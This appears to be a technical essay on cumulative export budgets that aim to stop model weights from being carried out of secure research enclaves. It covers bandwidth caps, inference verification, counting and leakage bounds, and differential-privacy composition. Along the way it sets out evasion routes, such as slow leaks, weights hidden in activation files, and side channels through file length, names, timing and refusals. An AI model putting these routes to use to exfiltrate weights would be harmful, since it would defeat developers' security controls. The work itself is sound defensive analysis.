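# Cumulative export budgets for AI model weights: accounting across sessions, projects and researchers

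## Why a limit on each export does not limit the total

A cumulative export budget limits the total data that may leave a secure computing environment over a stated period or over the life of the AI model inside it. It is meant to stop anyone from carrying the model out piece by piece. Such a budget is needed mostly when a developer lets outsiders study a model it does not want to release.

A model's weights are the learned numbers that make it up. Anyone with a working copy of them can run the model without the developer's safeguards, and the developer cannot take the copy back. Developers who worry about theft therefore keep the weights in an enclave, a secured computing environment that lets data out only through a controlled gate.

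Outside researchers can work inside such an enclave, and for some questions they have little choice. Studying how a model arrives at its answers requires reading its internal state while it runs, which an ordinary customer interface does not show. But results are of little use if they stay in the enclave. Other people have to check them, papers need tables and plots, and researchers do much of their analysis on their own machines, using logs or activations (the numbers a model computes internally as it processes a text) from the enclave. Any data that leaves is an export. Exports of activations are large. If a model's state at one layer is 10,000 numbers of two bytes each, the activations at that layer for 10,000 tokens (word fragments), or about fifteen pages of text, take up 200 megabytes.

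A limit on each export restricts the size of a file but not the number of files. A reviewer checks each file and rejects any above a certain size, but a researcher who takes out 200 MB every week stays within the rules each time and has 10.4 GB after a year. Forty such researchers have 416 GB.

### The size argument

Limiting outgoing data can help protect model weights because they are so large. It would do little to protect most secrets, such as a dissident's emails or a company's source code, because those files are small enough to fit under any workable limit. In *Preventing model exfiltration with upload limits*, Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher at the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, considers an attacker who has taken over every server that holds the weights. The attacker can still send out only as much data as the outgoing line carries. If the total that ever leaves is smaller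 than the model, the model cannot have left over that line, however badly the rest of the security failed.

Such a limit is also fairly simple to enforce, at least compared with keeping a skilled attacker out of complicated software. Greenblatt sketches a data centre with a single entrance and very few outgoing cables, which would be too slow to carry the weights out quickly. Optical splitters on the cables would feed several independent meters, possibly built by different manufacturers so that one hardware backdoor would not disable them all.

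The difficulty is fitting useful work under the limit. Greenblatt considered servers that answer customers, where the useful output is text. A developer that used vastly more computing power to run its best model than to train it would usually do better to train a better model. He therefore expects a top model to process at most ten or a hundred times as many tokens over its life as it was trained on, and perhaps fewer than it was trained on. The Chinchilla scaling law, a common rule for efficient training, calls for about twenty training tokens per parameter (a number the model learns in training). Most of the tokens a model processes are prompts, which need not leave the data centre. By this rough estimate, a developer's best model might generate about as many tokens over its life as it has parameters, though Greenblatt calls this ratio the main source of uncertainty in the proposal.

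Compression further reduces the data that must leave the protected zone. The developer runs a weaker model, one it could accept losing, both inside and outside the zone. The inner servers then send only the information needed to correct the weaker model's predictions, so a token that the weaker model predicts correctly takes almost no data to send.

Greenblatt did the calculation for GPT-6, then still hypothetical, assuming a size of 100 terabytes. If it wrote a 100,000-token book for each of eight billion people, it would produce 8 × 10¹⁴ tokens. Compressed to an optimistic 0.1 bits per token, the books would take up 10 terabytes, a tenth of the model's size. His colleague Fabien Roger got below one bit per token in an experiment with small models, but Greenblatt thought 0.1 unlikely without further measures. At one bit per token, the books would take up 100 terabytes, as much as the model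 itself.

He gave about a 25% chance that upload limits could, relatively cheaply, make it impossible to extract the weights without physically breaching the data centre, and about a 60% chance that serious effort on compression and upload limits would be a useful line of defence even without a strong guarantee. He also wrote that he was not a security expert and that no expert had reviewed the post, so these estimates are one informed person's guesses.

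An attacker may not need the whole file, so the quantity that matters for a budget is the payload, the smallest amount of data from which an outsider could rebuild a useful copy of the model. Greenblatt expected that an attacker able to run code on the servers could compress the weights by some constant factor. The attacker might also distil the model, training a smaller one to imitate it, and steal that instead. He thought distillation would be hard to hide, since it uses many processors for a long time, and not clearly easier than training a model from scratch elsewhere. His argument is weaker for a research enclave whose users have a legitimate allocation of processors and a legitimate reason to train small models on the large one's outputs.

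### What developers have built and specified

When Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 under stricter security rules in May 2025, it announced that it had put "preliminary egress bandwidth controls" in place. These limit the rate of outgoing traffic, so anyone copying the weights must either take a long time or cause a visible surge that security systems can block. The company expected eventually to lower the limits enough to make stealing the weights before detection very difficult, even for an attacker who had otherwise significantly compromised its systems.

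Anthropic's Risk Report of February 2026 still listed the control, placing it first among ten notable security controls, and said it makes the theft of "multi-terabyte model weights" slower and easier to detect. According to *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a post on the security blog ai.rud.is, the August report also includes the control in a list of ten, but redacts caveats on six of them without indicating which six. Neither the 2025 announcement nor the February list gives a figure for the rate or mentions a total.

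In the February report, Anthropic says its protections do not aim to stop "sophisticated insiders", which it defines as insiders who have persistent access to systems that process the weights, or who can request such access for a limited time. A visiting researcher with a place in an enclave has much the same access. A bandwidth control that works well against an intruder from the internet may therefore do little to stop a researcher whom the developer invited in.

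The SL5 Task Force, which plans for much stronger attackers, gives the most explicit specification in *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026), a preliminary draft published in March. Security Level 5 (SL5) is the top grade on a scale that the RAND Corporation published in 2024, and it means a fair chance of withstanding the most capable states. According to the group's *The Security Level 5 Taskforce*, it brings together AI laboratories, data centre operators, chip providers and national-security leaders so that American laboratories could reach SL5 within three to six months of choosing to. The draft standard builds on an American government catalogue of security controls, and the relevant entry is SC-7(10), "Prevent Exfiltration".

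For that control, the draft requires a physical limit on the bandwidth out of each "Weight Enclave", enforced in hardware so that it holds even if every other mechanism fails. Organisations set the limit themselves, based on the model's size and the attackers they expect, so that theft becomes "infeasible within acceptable time scales". They also add other measures, including "bandwidth accounting and monitoring". Thiergart and colleagues state that this approach assumes the model is much larger than the outputs that need to cross the boundary, and that organisations need different controls where it is not. To save bandwidth, they suggest aggregating results inside the enclave and exporting only what is necessary, which is sensible advice for a research team too.

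Bandwidth accounting is the part of the control closest to a cumulative budget, but the guidance does not set a period over which to add up the traffic or a total at which exports must stop. Transfers too large for the bandwidth limit, such as those between two enclaves, travel on encrypted physical media. A ledger (the record of exports charged against a budget) would miss these transfers if it counted only network traffic.

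Elsewhere in the draft, Thiergart and colleagues describe a problem in AI chips similar to the one at the gate. They write that current chips have no mechanism against "composition attacks", in which an attacker commits a theft by combining operations that are each authorised.

### Rate caps and export budgets

A rate cap limits how much data may leave per unit of time, while an export budget limits the total that may leave over a stated period or the model's whole life. Under a cap of *r* gigabytes per week, up to *r* × *t* gigabytes can leave in *t* weeks, so a payload of any size *P* can leave in *P*/*r* weeks. The cap determines how soon this can happen, but prevents it only if the model's useful life is shorter than *P*/*r* weeks, in which case the cap amounts to a budget. Greenblatt's strongest version limited the lifetime total, whereas Anthropic describes a rate limit together with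 a detector.

A rate cap slows a leak, and its value depends on what the defender does with the extra time. *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration* (Rinberg, Karvonen and colleagues, 2025) sorts leaks by speed. A fast leak is over before anyone can intervene; the paper's example is 10,000 compromised servers that each send out one ten-thousandth of the weights. An intermediate leak takes days or weeks, long enough for a security team to notice and respond. A slow leak runs for months or years, and the stolen model may be out of date by the time the thief has all of it.

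A rate cap works well against a fast leak because it slows the leak to an intermediate rate. It helps against an intermediate leak if somebody is watching for it. It does very little against a slow leak, because traffic that stays under the cap week after week looks ordinary and sets off no alarm. The only remaining protection is that the model may lose its value before the leak is complete, which depends on the pace of AI progress.

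Rinberg and colleagues try to reduce how much data a thief can leak without being detected. Their system logs each prompt and answer with the random seed used to generate the answer. A separate, trusted server then reruns a random sample with the same seeds and compares the results token by token. Honest reruns differ slightly because of hardware rounding, so a thief can avoid detection only by hiding data within those small differences. On one open model with 30 billion parameters, this left less than 0.5% of the traffic usable for theft. At that rate, stealing a 1 TB model from servers that send out 1,000 GB a day would take more than 200 days instead of about one.

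That is a large gain, but 200 days is the time needed to move the full terabyte. At 0.5%, the thief can still move up to 5 GB a day, enough to take out a 50 GB payload in ten days. Rinberg and colleagues treat the weights as incompressible, which is a fair simplification for comparing defences but risky for setting a budget.

The method also depends on the setting. Like most of the published work on upload limits, it concerns servers that answer customers, where every output is text from a known model and a known sampling procedure. In a research enclave, the output comes from the researcher's own program. A trusted server could rerun that program, but if the program hides weights in the low-order digits of an activation file, the rerun will produce an identical file and the comparison will show no difference. Rinberg and colleagues say that their scheme offers no defence where the system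 is intended to reveal the weights. Research exports are also irregular. A researcher may normally export a large file of activations one week and nothing for the next two, so a bandwidth alarm could not easily distinguish theft from normal work.

Greenblatt proposed a middle zone next to the servers, chiefly for a laboratory's own researchers, where approved staff could use the model heavily. A restricted line would connect this zone to the outside world. He reasoned that for many types of research the data never has to leave the local network. He added that the developer could subsidise other heavy users to work there too, if their data did not need to leave. Outside researchers could also export less by doing the bulky analysis in the middle zone and sending out only its conclusions. They would still export some data, and those exports would add up over time.

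### Forty researchers and one model

An example with assumed figures shows how quickly approved exports can add up. A developer keeps a 1 TB model in use for two years, and the payload is 50 GB, a twentieth of the full file. Forty researchers have access to the enclave, eight at each of five institutions. Each exports 200 MB a week, and a reviewer approves every file. Together they export 8 GB a week, so the total passes 50 GB in the seventh week.

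| Who exports | Data per week | Weeks to reach 50 GB | Total over two years |
|---|---|---|---|
| One researcher | 200 MB | 250 | 20.8 GB |
| One institution | 1.6 GB | about 31 | 166.4 GB |
| All forty researchers | 8 GB | just over 6 | 832 GB |

A single researcher would need nearly five years to export the payload and runs out of time. One institution's exports exceed the payload in its eighth month, and the combined exports of all forty exceed it in the seventh week. Each individual's record is the same in the first row and the last. The rows differ only in whether the same party collects the exports outside, either through a plan or because one attacker has broken into everybody's computers.

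These times assume the worst case, in which every exported byte carries stolen weights. Greenblatt expected that attackers on customer-facing servers could use only a small fraction of the traffic, because users notice when answers look odd. Nobody reads the trailing digits of an activation file the way users read answers, so the usable fraction may well be higher in an enclave. Over two years, the forty researchers would have to hide weights in only about 6% of what they export, while the members of one institution acting alone would have to use about 30% of their exports.

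A low enough rate cap could limit the total. To keep two years of exports below 50 GB, the gate would have to limit all forty researchers together to about 480 MB a week, compared with the 8 GB they send now. Each researcher could then export about 12 MB a week, which in the model with 10,000 numbers per layer is the activations for roughly one page of text.

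## What a running total of exported bits proves

Unlike most security measures, a limit on total exported bits has a mathematical proof behind it. If few enough bits leave the enclave, an outsider can rebuild the weights from them only by an extremely lucky guess. The proof is short and assumes nothing about how an attacker works, but applying it requires knowing how many bits have left and how many an outsider needs, and both numbers are hard to determine.

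### The counting bound

Suppose a computer picks a secret whole number from 1 to 1,024 at random. An outsider with no information has a 1 in 1,024 chance, or 2^−10, of guessing it. If the computer then sends out a three-bit message, the message can take eight values, so the outsider can prepare at most eight guesses, one for each value. The outsider can be right only if the secret is among those eight numbers, so the chance of a correct guess is at most 8/1,024, or 1/128. A message that identifies which eighth of the range contains the secret achieves this maximum.

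The general argument has four steps.

1. Everything exported, taken together, can take at most 2^B different values. A record that is *B* bits long meets this condition automatically.
2. Any method of guessing assigns one guess to each possible record, so at most 2^B different guesses are in play.
3. Each of those guesses, taken alone, is right with probability at most 2^−n, because 2^−n is the success rate of the best blind guess.
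4. The chance that the right answer is anywhere among them is at most the sum, 2^B × 2^−n, which is 2^(B−n).

*Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse* (Dwork, Feldman and colleagues, 2015) proves the same inequality for an analyst who tests many ideas on one dataset. Seeing *k* bits of earlier results can multiply the analyst's chance of a false finding by at most 2^k.

*Leakage-Resilient Cryptography from Minimal Assumptions* uses another argument from cryptography to explain why small leaks do little harm. Suppose an outsider who reads the B exported bits succeeds with probability *p*. Another outsider, who reads nothing, could invent a record at random and apply the same method to it. The invented record matches the real one with probability at least 2^−B, so this blind attempt succeeds with probability at least *p* × 2^−B. No blind attempt can succeed with probability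 above 2^−n, so *p* is at most 2^(B−n).

If a 50 GB payload cannot be made smaller, *n* is 400 billion bits. Exports of 49 GB leave the outsider eight billion bits short, so the chance of success is at most one in 2 to the power of eight billion. At 50 GB, the bound allows certain success. The bound works as a threshold because it stays negligible until the total is almost 50 GB.

None of the four steps depends on what the exports mean. The bound holds whether the files are plots, tables or encrypted archives, whether or not the program that wrote them is malicious, and even if the outsider has unlimited computing power. A reviewer at the gate therefore only needs to count each file's bits correctly, without understanding the contents.

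### Dependent requests and separate sessions

The counting bound holds even when researchers choose each request based on earlier results, as they usually do, although this habit invalidates many other statistical guarantees. If a ten-bit file leaves on Monday and a five-bit file on Friday, there are at most 2^10 possible Monday files and, for each of them, at most 2^5 possible Friday files. The pair can therefore take at most 2^15 values, even if Monday's result determined Friday's request. Multiplying the possibilities adds the bits, so a ledger only has to add up file sizes, whether the requests came from one person or two.

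*Leakage Resilience and the Bounded Retrieval Model*, by Alwen, Dodis and Wichs, surveys a branch of cryptography that uses the same rule. An attacker may learn about a secret key repeatedly and adaptively, as long as the total amount stays below a fixed limit. Some designs deliberately make keys enormous so that they are difficult to steal unnoticed, and AI model weights are already that large.

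### Min-entropy and maximal leakage

The number *n* is the secret's min-entropy, which is the base-2 logarithm of one divided by the probability of the most likely value. The best blind guess is right with probability 2^−n. *Fuzzy Extractors*, a paper on deriving keys from noisy data such as fingerprints, proves the counting bound in terms of min-entropy, showing that *B* bits of exports lower it by at most *B*. This is an average over the possible exports, so a particular export can lower it by more. The same paper shows that the chance of losing more than *B* + *k* bits is at most 2^−k, so a much larger loss is very unlikely.

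Size is a crude measure of leakage, since a large file may contain little about the weights. Issa, Wagner and Kamath (2018), in *An Operational Approach to Information Leakage*, define a finer one, maximal leakage. It is the logarithm of the largest factor by which seeing an export *y* can raise an outsider's chance of guessing anything that depends on the secret *x*. That definition ranges over every conceivable target, but they show that it reduces to a short formula:

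maximal leakage = log Σ_y max_x P(y|x)

The calculation takes the probability of each possible export *y* under the secret that makes it most likely, adds these probabilities over all exports, and takes the logarithm of the sum. Suppose the secret is 00, 01, 10 or 11, all equally likely.

| Export | Sum of the largest probabilities | Maximal leakage | Chance of guessing the secret |
|---|---|---|---|
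| Nothing | 1 | 0 bits | 1/4 |
| First digit, wrong one time in four | 3/4 + 3/4 = 1.5 | 0.58 bits | 3/8 |
| First digit, always right | 1 + 1 = 2 | 1 bit | 1/2 |
| First digit, always right, sent twice | 1 + 1 = 2 | 1 bit | 1/2 |
| Both digits | 1 + 1 + 1 + 1 = 4 | 2 bits | 1 |

In every row, the chance of guessing correctly is 1/4 times the sum. Maximal leakage never exceeds the logarithm of the number of possible exports, and the two are equal for a program without randomness. That logarithm, the counting bound, is therefore the amount to deduct from the budget when only the program's possible outputs are known.

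Mutual information, the more familiar measure, can badly understate the danger because it is an average. Issa and colleagues repeat an example by Smith, worked here with an 80-bit secret. The first export gives the whole secret if it is divisible by eight, and otherwise gives only the number 1. The second always gives the first 11 bits. Mutual information is about 10.2 bits for the first export and 11 for the second, so the second looks slightly worse. But an outsider who sees the first export can name the secret at least one time in eight, while one who sees the second has only a 2^−69 chance of guessing it. Maximal leakage is 77 bits for the first and 11 for the second. A budget that limited the average size of exports would have the same flaw as mutual information, so the limit has to apply to the actual total.

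Issa and colleagues prove that the measure stays the same if the outsider chooses what to guess after seeing the export, gets several guesses, or values some successes more than others. Accepting an approximate answer, within a set distance of the truth, doesn't increase the gain either. The blind outsider gets the same freedom, and this changes *n*. Somebody who can test a million candidate models has about 20 bits more to work with than somebody who gets one try. That difference is negligible compared with 400 billion bits, but it matters a great deal for a short password.

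### Why repeats cost almost nothing

The sum of exported file sizes never understates how much information has leaked, but it can greatly overstate it, because sending the same bit twice adds two bits to the total and leaks only one. If a researcher loses a 200 MB file and exports an identical copy, the outsider learns only which old file was exported again. In a ledger with 4,160 earlier files (one a week from each of forty researchers for two years), identifying that file takes about 12 bits, compared with 1.6 billion for a new file of the same size. The developer can count the lower figure if the gate itself compares the two files and finds them identical. Likewise, one file that forty people share counts as a single release.

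If the export repeats the first digit with fresh random errors each time, several copies together reveal more than one, because the outsider can take a majority vote. With an error rate of one in four, three copies leak 0.75 bits and eleven leak 0.95, while adding up the separate leakages gives 1.75 and 6.4. The actual leakage can never exceed one bit, because there is only one digit to learn. Wu, Issa and colleagues (2021) prove in *Strong Asymptotic Composition Theorems for Sibson Mutual Information* that leakage from repeated independent looks approaches a ceiling exponentially fast, while the simple sum usually grows without limit.

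They assume that the designer knows the probabilities exactly and that the looks are independent. A gatekeeper dealing with other people's programs cannot assume this, so the cautious rule is still to add up the leakage of each export. Esposito, Gastpar and Issa (2019), in *A New Approach to Adaptive Data Analysis and Learning via Maximal Leakage*, show that adding is valid for noisy exports even when each request depends on earlier results, provided each export's leakage stays within its limit for every possible history. This holds because maximal leakage depends on which secrets are possible, not on how likely each one is. Earlier exports can make some secrets more likely or rule some out, but neither raises the leakage of the next export. They also show that later processing outside the enclave cannot increase the leakage from earlier exports.

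### The same bound for a server that writes text

Rinberg and colleagues prove a bound of this form for their system, in which a trusted server reruns a sample of a model's answers. They frame the problem as a game. A program inside the data centre receives a random string of *n* bits, which represents the weights, and writes an answer. A checking rule, called the warden, flags the answer or lets it pass. A second program, outside the data centre, then tries to reproduce the string. The two programs can agree on a method beforehand, and they win if the second program reproduces the string exactly and the warden has flagged nothing.

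The warden flags answers that an honest run with the recorded random seed would be too unlikely to produce. If an answer has ℓ tokens and the threshold is τ bits per token, it can pass only if its probability is at least 2^(−ℓτ). At most 2^(ℓτ) answers can be that probable, since probabilities add up to one. By Theorem 5.1, the attackers' chance exceeds the blind chance, 2^−n, by at most (2^(ℓτ) − 1)/2^n. Adding the blind chance to this excess gives an upper limit of 2^(ℓτ−n), which is the counting bound with *B* equal to ℓτ.

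The gain comes from a smaller *B*, because Rinberg and colleagues count only the texts the warden would accept, not every text the connection could carry. To measure this, they had four open models, with 3 to 30 billion parameters, answer 500 prompts from a public collection of chats. At each position, they counted the tokens the warden would have accepted and added the logarithm of that number to the total. A suspicious token added more, and one that was also far down the model's own ranking added the logarithm of the vocabulary size. These totals gave the 0.5% figure for the largest model, at a false-positive rate below 1%.

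The figure is an upper limit for those prompts because it counts everything the checker would accept, not just the results of particular attacks. It is not known how the figure would change on prompts chosen by an attacker. In the experiments, hardware rounding left the next token undecided at only about 2% of tokens. If the outsider also lacks the seed and the attacker has little time to search, a second theorem lowers the limit to slightly over 0.02 bits per token. That theorem assumes the undecided tokens occur independently, but an attacker might arrange for them not to.

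The theorem holds only under certain conditions. No information may leave through a side channel, such as the timing of messages or a technician's laptop. A log that nobody can alter must record every input, output and seed. The trusted server must be honest, and the attacker must be unable to predict which answers it will check. The real weights must be as incompressible as the random string in the game. A ledger for a research enclave needs most of the same conditions, and the last causes the most trouble.

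### What the meter has to count

The number *B* covers every difference an outsider could observe. File contents make up nearly all of it, but a file's existence, length, name and timing can also vary, as can the gate's decision. A free choice of one day out of seven carries log₂ 7, or about 2.8, bits. If a file can be any length up to 200 MB, which is 1.6 billion bits, its length alone can carry about 31 bits (28 if lengths come in whole bytes). A ledger that counts only the contents of each file misses these bits, so it should add a fixed number of bits per file for the length. A name of twenty characters, drawn from 26 letters and ten digits, can carry 103 bits.

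Refusals also count toward the total. When a reviewer refuses a file because of something in it, the researcher learns one bit even though the file stays inside. One bit is harmless, but a researcher who can submit unlimited files can collect unlimited bits this way, so the gate has to limit requests as well as exports.

Together these extras come to about 138 bits per export. Over two years, the 4,160 exports of forty researchers would carry about 574,000 bits this way, or 72 kilobytes. That is negligible next to a 50 GB payload, and a developer can account for it by deducting a small fixed number of bits from the budget for each request. The deduction matters a good deal if the enclave also holds short secrets, because 72 kilobytes could carry a 256-bit encryption key more than two thousand times over.

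An enclave can easily limit leakage through timing, since few researchers need a file within the hour. Issa and colleagues compare delaying each network packet by a random time with sending packets in batches at fixed times. In their example, batching leaked a quarter less for the same limit on the average wait. Longer intervals between batches can reduce the leakage as far as the designer likes. If at most *m* packets leave in each batch, the leakage is log(*m* + 1) per interval. A gate that released at most ten files every Friday afternoon, in a standard order, would reveal at most 3.5 bits a week through the number of files and their timing.

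The running total also needs to include bits exported by every route. If researchers view their work on a screen outside the enclave, the screen image is an export, and a day of remote work could easily export more bits than the files that pass the gate. Disks that staff carry out also count. So do the answers the same model gives to ordinary customers, unless the developer treats them as something outsiders already know and lowers *n* to match.

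Sometimes an export should count for far fewer bits than its file size. Suppose a table reports 100 accuracy scores, each from 0.0 to 100.0 with one decimal place. A score has 1,001 possible values, or just under 10 bits, so the table carries about 1,000 bits. As a spreadsheet it might take up 50 KB, or 400,000 bits. The developer can safely count the lower figure against the budget only if the gate discards the submitted spreadsheet and builds a new one from the 100 numbers. Otherwise, any of the file's 400,000 bits could carry information.

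### How many bits an outsider needs

The size of the weight file is too high a value for *n*, because a useful copy of the model can be rebuilt from a smaller payload. If any method can rebuild one from *P* bits, a blind guess at those bits succeeds with probability at least 2^−P, so *n* can be no larger than *P*. Brown, Rivera and colleagues (2026), in *Aggressive Compression Enables LLM Weight Theft*, estimated that the payload is 16 to 100 times smaller than the weight file, or about 10 to 60 GB for a 1 TB model, and found signs that larger models compress better. Forty researchers exporting a combined 8 GB a week would pass 10 GB in their second week.

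Each result of this kind sets a new upper bound on *n*, but the proof needs a lower bound. Establishing one would require ruling out every better compression method that might be invented, which no experiment can do. I would therefore not read much into the tiny probabilities above. They apply to an outsider who is certainly a gigabyte short, while real estimates of the payload are uncertain by a factor of several. A developer has to allow for that uncertainty by setting the budget far below the estimate, and even then a later estimate could fall below the number of bits researchers have already exported.

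What outsiders already know lowers *n* further. In *Fuzzy Extractors*, the count starts from the min-entropy that remains given the outsider's other knowledge, and *B* bits of exports reduce it by at most *B*. If the developer built its model by further training an open one, anyone can download the starting point, and only the changes, which may be small, are secret. *Text Compression Can Help Secure Model Weights*, a blog post by one of the researchers behind a 2026 paper on compression, considers an organisation that runs a public model with a private adapter, a small set of extra weights that specialises the model for a task and can be as small as 10 to 200 MB. The post roughly estimates that a team of about twenty people who work on AI safety sends out 5 GB a week through ordinary use of AI models, enough to carry the adapter in between twenty minutes and eight hours. In the enclave with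 forty researchers, a single approved weekly file would be large enough to carry it.

Treating weights as random also ignores the training run that produced them. Somebody with the developer's code, data and random seeds could in principle repeat the run and get nearly the same weights without any exports. Against an outsider with unlimited computing power, *n* is therefore no larger than the amount of information the outsider lacks about the code, data and seeds. In practice, the cost of repeating the run protects developers. The counting bound holds however much computing power an outsider has, but any realistic value of *n* depends on that power being limited.

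The bound applies to one definition of success at a time, so a budget that rules out a complete copy may still allow a partial one. If the payload for the whole model is 50 GB and a particular tenth of it needs 5 GB, a 20 GB budget rules out a copy of the whole model but could let that tenth out four times over. Whether a tenth of a model is worth anything depends on which tenth it is and who gets it. A developer who thinks a component is valuable by itself needs a separate, smaller *n* for it.

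A budget in gigabytes does not protect short secrets. An encryption key is 32 bytes, and the description of a valuable training trick might fit on a page. The only remedies are to keep such secrets out of the enclave or to have somebody read what leaves. Reading exports relies on a reviewer's judgement, which the counting bound had made unnecessary.

### Making honest exports cheaper

A developer can lower the budget without hurting research if honest exports can be compressed. In *Haiku to Opus in Just 10 bits*, Rinberg, Carrell and colleagues (2026) measured how far text written by language models can be compressed. Their basic tool is arithmetic coding with a weaker model at both ends, as in Greenblatt's scheme. The more probable the text is under this model, the shorter its code. The receiver can rebuild the original exactly, and the meter counts only the code that crossed the boundary.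 The bound still holds if an attacker controls the sender, because it applies to whatever bits are sent.

| Method | Material | Compressed size as a share of the original |
|---|---|---|
| gzip, a standard compressor | Chat logs | 0.77 |
| Arithmetic coding with a 7-billion-parameter model | Chat logs | 0.18 |
| The same, with an adapter trained on the topic | Chat logs | 0.09 |
| Short rewrite, then arithmetic coding | Competition mathematics | 0.034 to 0.039 |
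| Ten yes/no answers | Mathematics, science and code | 0.0006 to 0.004 |

The rows use different material, so their results are not directly comparable. Rinberg and colleagues applied gzip to tokens, which is why its result here looks worse than the one third it usually achieves on text.

The first three methods return the exact text. In rewriting, the model shortens its own answer but keeps enough for a reader to infer the result. This suits a chatbot better than a research log, where the exact wording may be the data.

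The last row describes a protocol modelled on the game of twenty questions. A small model outside attempts a problem, then asks a large model inside ten yes/no questions about its attempt. The large model can work out the questions by simulating the small one, so only the ten answers have to leave. Of the problems the small model failed and the large one could solve, the protocol recovered 23% to 72% on easier tests and 7% to 38% on harder ones.

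Those figures overstate how much the ten bits helped. The compression ratio is real, but the bits accounted for only a small part of the improvement in most of these tests. When the small model answered its own questions, without help from the large one, it still scored 19% against 23% on school mathematics and 36% against 38% on short programming tasks. The large model also had access to the correct answers when it replied.

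The blog post converts the ratios into theft times for a 1 TB model whose servers send out 1 TB of text a day. Topic adapters let the cap fall by a factor of ten, which lengthens the theft from one day to ten. Ten-bit answers would lengthen it to 250 days if they worked reliably, but according to the post they do not yet. These times assume that the thief needs the full terabyte. With a 50 GB payload, the ten days become half a day and the 250 days become 12.5.

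Both ends must also compute exactly the same predictions, which is an engineering obstacle because ordinary hardware rounding can make the predictions differ slightly. One mismatch can garble everything after it.

The larger limitation for research exports is that Rinberg and colleagues compressed text, while activations account for most of the volume in the enclave with forty researchers. There is no obvious way for a small public model to predict the activations of a different, secret model. Storing each activation value in one byte instead of two would halve the bits counted against the budget. Further reductions have to come from exporting conclusions instead of data.

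Those savings can be very large when results are mostly predictable. Dwork and colleagues designed SparseValidate for analysts who check their findings against a protected dataset and usually get the answer they expect. Only the unexpected answers need to be recorded, so the whole exchange can be described in few bits. If a researcher puts 1,000 yes/no questions to the enclave and the gate stops answering after the tenth "no", the complete set of replies carries about 78 bits, which is less than the budget deducts for a single file name.

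## How differential privacy keeps a running account

A budget in bits counts the size of a release, regardless of its content. Statisticians who publish results from confidential records instead measure how far a release shifts the odds between two versions of the data. Their system, differential privacy, dates from 2006 and has detailed rules for adding up many small privacy losses, including those from unplanned requests. It protects one person's record in a database, and whether it can also protect model weights is a separate question.

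Steinke (2022), in *Composition of Differential Privacy & Privacy Amplification by Subsampling*, gives an example of releases that are harmless on their own but reveal private information when combined. An employer that pays for health insurance may see a regularly updated count of employees in treatment for cancer. The count names nobody, but if it rises by one on the day a new employee starts, the employer can infer that the new employee is being treated for cancer.

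### Epsilon, delta and noise

Two databases are neighbours if they differ in only one person's record. A randomised analysis *M* is (ε, δ)-differentially private if, for all neighbours *x* and *x′* and every set *S* of possible outputs,

P[M(x) ∈ S] ≤ e^ε × P[M(x′) ∈ S] + δ

Every result must therefore be almost as likely with a given person's record as without it. Epsilon (ε) limits the ratio between the two probabilities. At ε = 0.01 they can differ by about 1%, and at ε = 1 by a factor of 2.7. With a probability of up to delta (δ), the analysis may break this limit, even by publishing the record outright. Steinke's example values are an ε of about 1 and a δ of at most one in a million.

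The usual way to meet this condition is to add random noise. If the data holder adds noise from a Laplace distribution with scale 1/ε, the probability density of the published value falls by a factor of e^ε for each unit of distance from the true count. Adding or removing one person changes the true count by at most 1, so it changes the likelihood of any published value by at most that factor. At ε = 0.01 the noise has a standard deviation of about 141, which makes a count of fifty employees useless but hardly affects a count of five million voters.

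Further calculations on a published noisy result cause no additional privacy loss, provided they don't use the original data again. Suppose somebody turns the published number into a chart. The numbers that would produce a particular chart form a set *S*, and the inequality already covers every such set. Because of this property, called post-processing, the data holder doesn't have to track what happens to a result after publication.

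Answering the same question repeatedly with fresh noise reveals more each time, because the noise averages out. If the data holder publishes the same count 10,000 times with fresh noise at ε = 0.01, the average has a standard deviation of only 1.4. That is almost precise enough to show whether one person is in the data, although each publication alone reveals next to nothing.

### Basic and advanced composition

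The privacy loss of an output *y* is the logarithm of a ratio of probabilities:

loss(y) = ln( P[M(x) = y] / P[M(x′) = y] )

Here *x* is the real database and *x′* a neighbour. The loss is positive when the output is more likely under the real database than under the neighbour, and negative when it is less likely. Probabilities multiply over successive releases, so their logarithms add. If δ is zero, each loss lies between −ε and ε, so the total can't exceed the sum of the epsilons, a result called basic composition. Nonzero deltas also add up.

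By this rule, 10,000 releases at ε = 0.01 have a total epsilon of 100. That permits a ratio of e^100, or about 10^43, which is no protection.

Steinke shows that simple addition can't be improved if the limit has to hold for every possible output. With Laplace noise on *k* counts, some outputs reach the full sum, but only when all *k* noise values are positive, which happens with probability 2^−k. Nobody will ever see this with 10,000 releases, so a rule that excludes very unlikely outputs can give a much lower total.

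Advanced composition is such a rule. For *k* releases that each have the same epsilon and a delta of zero, the version in Rogers, Roth and colleagues (2016), in *Privacy Odometers and Filters*, is

ε_total = k × ε × (e^ε − 1) + ε × √(2k × ln(1/δ))

where δ is the chance of failure that the data holder accepts for the whole series. With 10,000 releases at 0.01 and δ of one in a million, the first term is 10,000 × 0.01 × 0.01005, or about 1.0. The second is 0.01 × √(20,000 × 13.8), or about 5.3. The total is about 6.3 instead of 100.

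The saving arises because losses partly cancel. For example, a release might answer a yes/no question about one record truthfully with probability 50.25% and falsely otherwise. Its epsilon is 0.01, since 50.25 divided by 49.75 is about e^0.01. A true answer has a loss of +0.01 and a false one a loss of −0.01. Over 10,000 answers, the total loss averages only 0.5, because true answers barely outnumber false ones, and its standard deviation is 1. The total would reach 100 only if every answer were true.

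This example covers more than yes/no questions. As Rogers and colleagues explain, Kairouz, Oh and Viswanath showed that, for any two neighbouring databases, post-processing can turn such a slightly biased answer into the output of any differentially private analysis with the same epsilon. If delta isn't zero, the answer also needs a small chance of revealing the truth. A bound that holds for these biased answers therefore holds for any analysis with the same epsilon and delta.

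The formula helps mainly with long series of small releases, because its main term grows with the square root of the number of releases. At ε = 0.01, simple addition gives a lower total for fewer than about 28 releases. A total of 6.3 is still a weak guarantee. An observer who starts at even odds on whether a person is in the database could move to odds of more than 500 to 1 after seeing the releases. To keep the total at 1, the data holder could allow 100 releases under simple addition, or about 350 under a slightly tighter version of the advanced formula.

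### Research without a fixed plan

These composition theorems let an analyst choose each question after seeing the previous answers, but the analyst must fix the number of questions and the epsilon of each before asking the first. Rogers, Roth, Ullman and Vadhan pointed out that people generally overlook this condition. The condition suits an algorithm that runs for a set number of steps. A researcher usually can't meet it, because they may need ten more queries, or one much more precise query, to follow up an odd result.

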